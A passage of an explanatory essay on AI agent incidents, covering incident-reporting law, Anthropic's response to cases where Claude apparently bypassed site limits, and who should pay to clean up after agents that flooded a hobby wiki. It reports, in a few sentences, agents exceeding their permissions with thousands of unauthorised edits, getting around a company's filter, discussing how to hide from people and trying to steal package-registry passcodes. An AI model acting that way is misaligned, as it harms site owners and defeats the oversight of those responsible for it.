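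Once it had found the cases, Anthropic responded better than OpenAI did with the wiki. It notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House and published the report itself. It left out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. This makes realistic testing harder, but Anthropic is right to check the monitoring first, because outsiders shouldn't bear the risk while a company does so. The suspension covers only evaluations, though. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, notes that the reported behaviour also occurred in internal use, which needs its own list of permitted sites.

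### When the law requires a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report incidents. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds precise deadlines. In October the White House also told AI companies to report incidents.

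| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or stealing a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Without undue delay |
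| EU code of practice | The same events, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest |
| White House directive | Unauthorised behaviour by agents | Immediately |

Thousands of unwanted posts probably don't meet the threshold in SB 53. Nobody died or was injured. The agents did get around OpenAI's filter and discussed how to hide from people, which resembles deceiving the developer. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A prosecutor would have to argue that lists of wages on a wiki showed a materially greater risk of such an incident. Johnston also thinks that the US transparency laws passed so far don't cover these events.

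The EU rules fit slightly better. A dormant wiki isn't critical infrastructure, and a few weeks of clean-up is hardly serious harm to property. But the attempts to steal passcodes from RubyGems would be much closer to a serious cybersecurity breach, if the agents were OpenAI's and the attempts succeeded. The dispute over whether the AI Act covers models still in training also applies here.

OpenAI claimed that no standard existed, but The Next Web points out that the company has signed the whole code. This only partly answers the claim, because the code sets deadlines for serious incidents and leaves lesser misbehaviour to the company. The same is true of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on reporting critical safety incidents. If the wiki incident qualified as serious, the code's deadlines ran from when OpenAI became aware of it. Counting from June 21, a five-day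 deadline would have fallen on June 26 and a fifteen-day deadline on July 6. The European Commission wouldn't say when it received OpenAI's report on the wiki. OpenAI may have filed the report as a precaution, so it doesn't show that the company thought the incident met the threshold.

The White House directive has the lowest reporting threshold of the four. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) traces it to Anthropic's incidents on government systems, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) names the visa applications as the trigger. The new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, described disclosure as "not optional". Thousands of edits by agents that had no permission to write would seem to count as unauthorised behaviour, but the directive came too late to apply to DseWiki. The administration has not specified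 penalties, according to *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (AiSeek, 2026), so a company cannot know the consequences of not reporting an incident on a hobby wiki.

Constantin (2026) writes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that by November the task force was discussing how to get critical sectors to report attacks that use AI. Such reports could help officials spot agents that a company has missed, but they wouldn't cover sites outside those sectors, such as a chemistry class's wiki.

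All four rules send the report to a public authority, and none gives the owner of an affected site a right to see it. California exempts reports under SB 53 from its public records law. The four rules also don't cover many agent operators. If Ines's agent floods the weather forum, she has no duty to report under SB 53 or the AI Act because she didn't develop the model. Notifying the site would take her ten minutes. A legislator who wanted to help site owners could require any operator that learns of unapproved changes to notify the site within a few days, even if the changes did no harm.

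### Who pays for the clean-up

Wikimedia demands that AI companies monitor their agents, and Leitner considers the people behind the agents responsible. Both positions put the cost on the operator, which can prevent the next incident most cheaply. Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, says the foundation is already paying for the extra traffic and that the burden also falls on smaller organisations.

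Jamie Beckland of the firm APIContext agrees that Wikimedia's findings point to a serious failure by the AI company, but told Muncaster that every organisation with a public service must now be able to recognise and block agents. That is sensible advice for a university with a security team, but a lot to ask of a teacher who set up a wiki in 2008. A site owner who follows it still bears the burden of the operator's mistake.

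The quickest remedy is for operators to pay voluntarily at a published hourly rate. Paying $1,500 to each of 100 organisations would have cost OpenAI $150,000, less than a third of what it says it spends in a day reviewing its agents' activity. California courts generally don't accept an offer to settle as proof of liability, though a company's lawyers may worry that payment looks like an admission of fault. A more serious weakness is that the operator decides whom to pay, and a site owner who never learns whose agents posted gets nothing.

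Another proposal is to make operators buy insurance, as car owners must. The European Parliament asked for this in 2020 for high-risk AI systems, and the Commission's withdrawn AI Liability Directive left the question for a later review. Insurers could demand logs and a tested way to stop the agents before selling a policy, and charge careless operators more. But they have few past losses on which to base prices, and hobbyists like Ines might not be able to afford the premium. Liability insurance also pays only what the insured person legally owes. If the law doesn't compensate a volunteer's lost evenings, the insurer would pay DseWiki nothing for them, so legislators would have to change the liability rules first.

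A shared fund could pay site owners who can't identify the operator. The United States has such a fund for oil spills, financed largely by a tax on each barrel. It can pay for a clean-up when nobody knows who spilled the oil. Suppose a similar fund for agents paid $1,500 to each of 2,000 sites a year, or $3 million in total. If operators started a billion agents a year, a charge of 0.3 cents per agent would cover it. But checking the claims might cost nearly as much as paying them, because anyone can fill a wiki with strange posts and blame an agent. A flat charge would also make careful operators pay for careless ones. The fund could reduce both problems by requiring server logs with each claim and recovering the money from any operator who is later identified.
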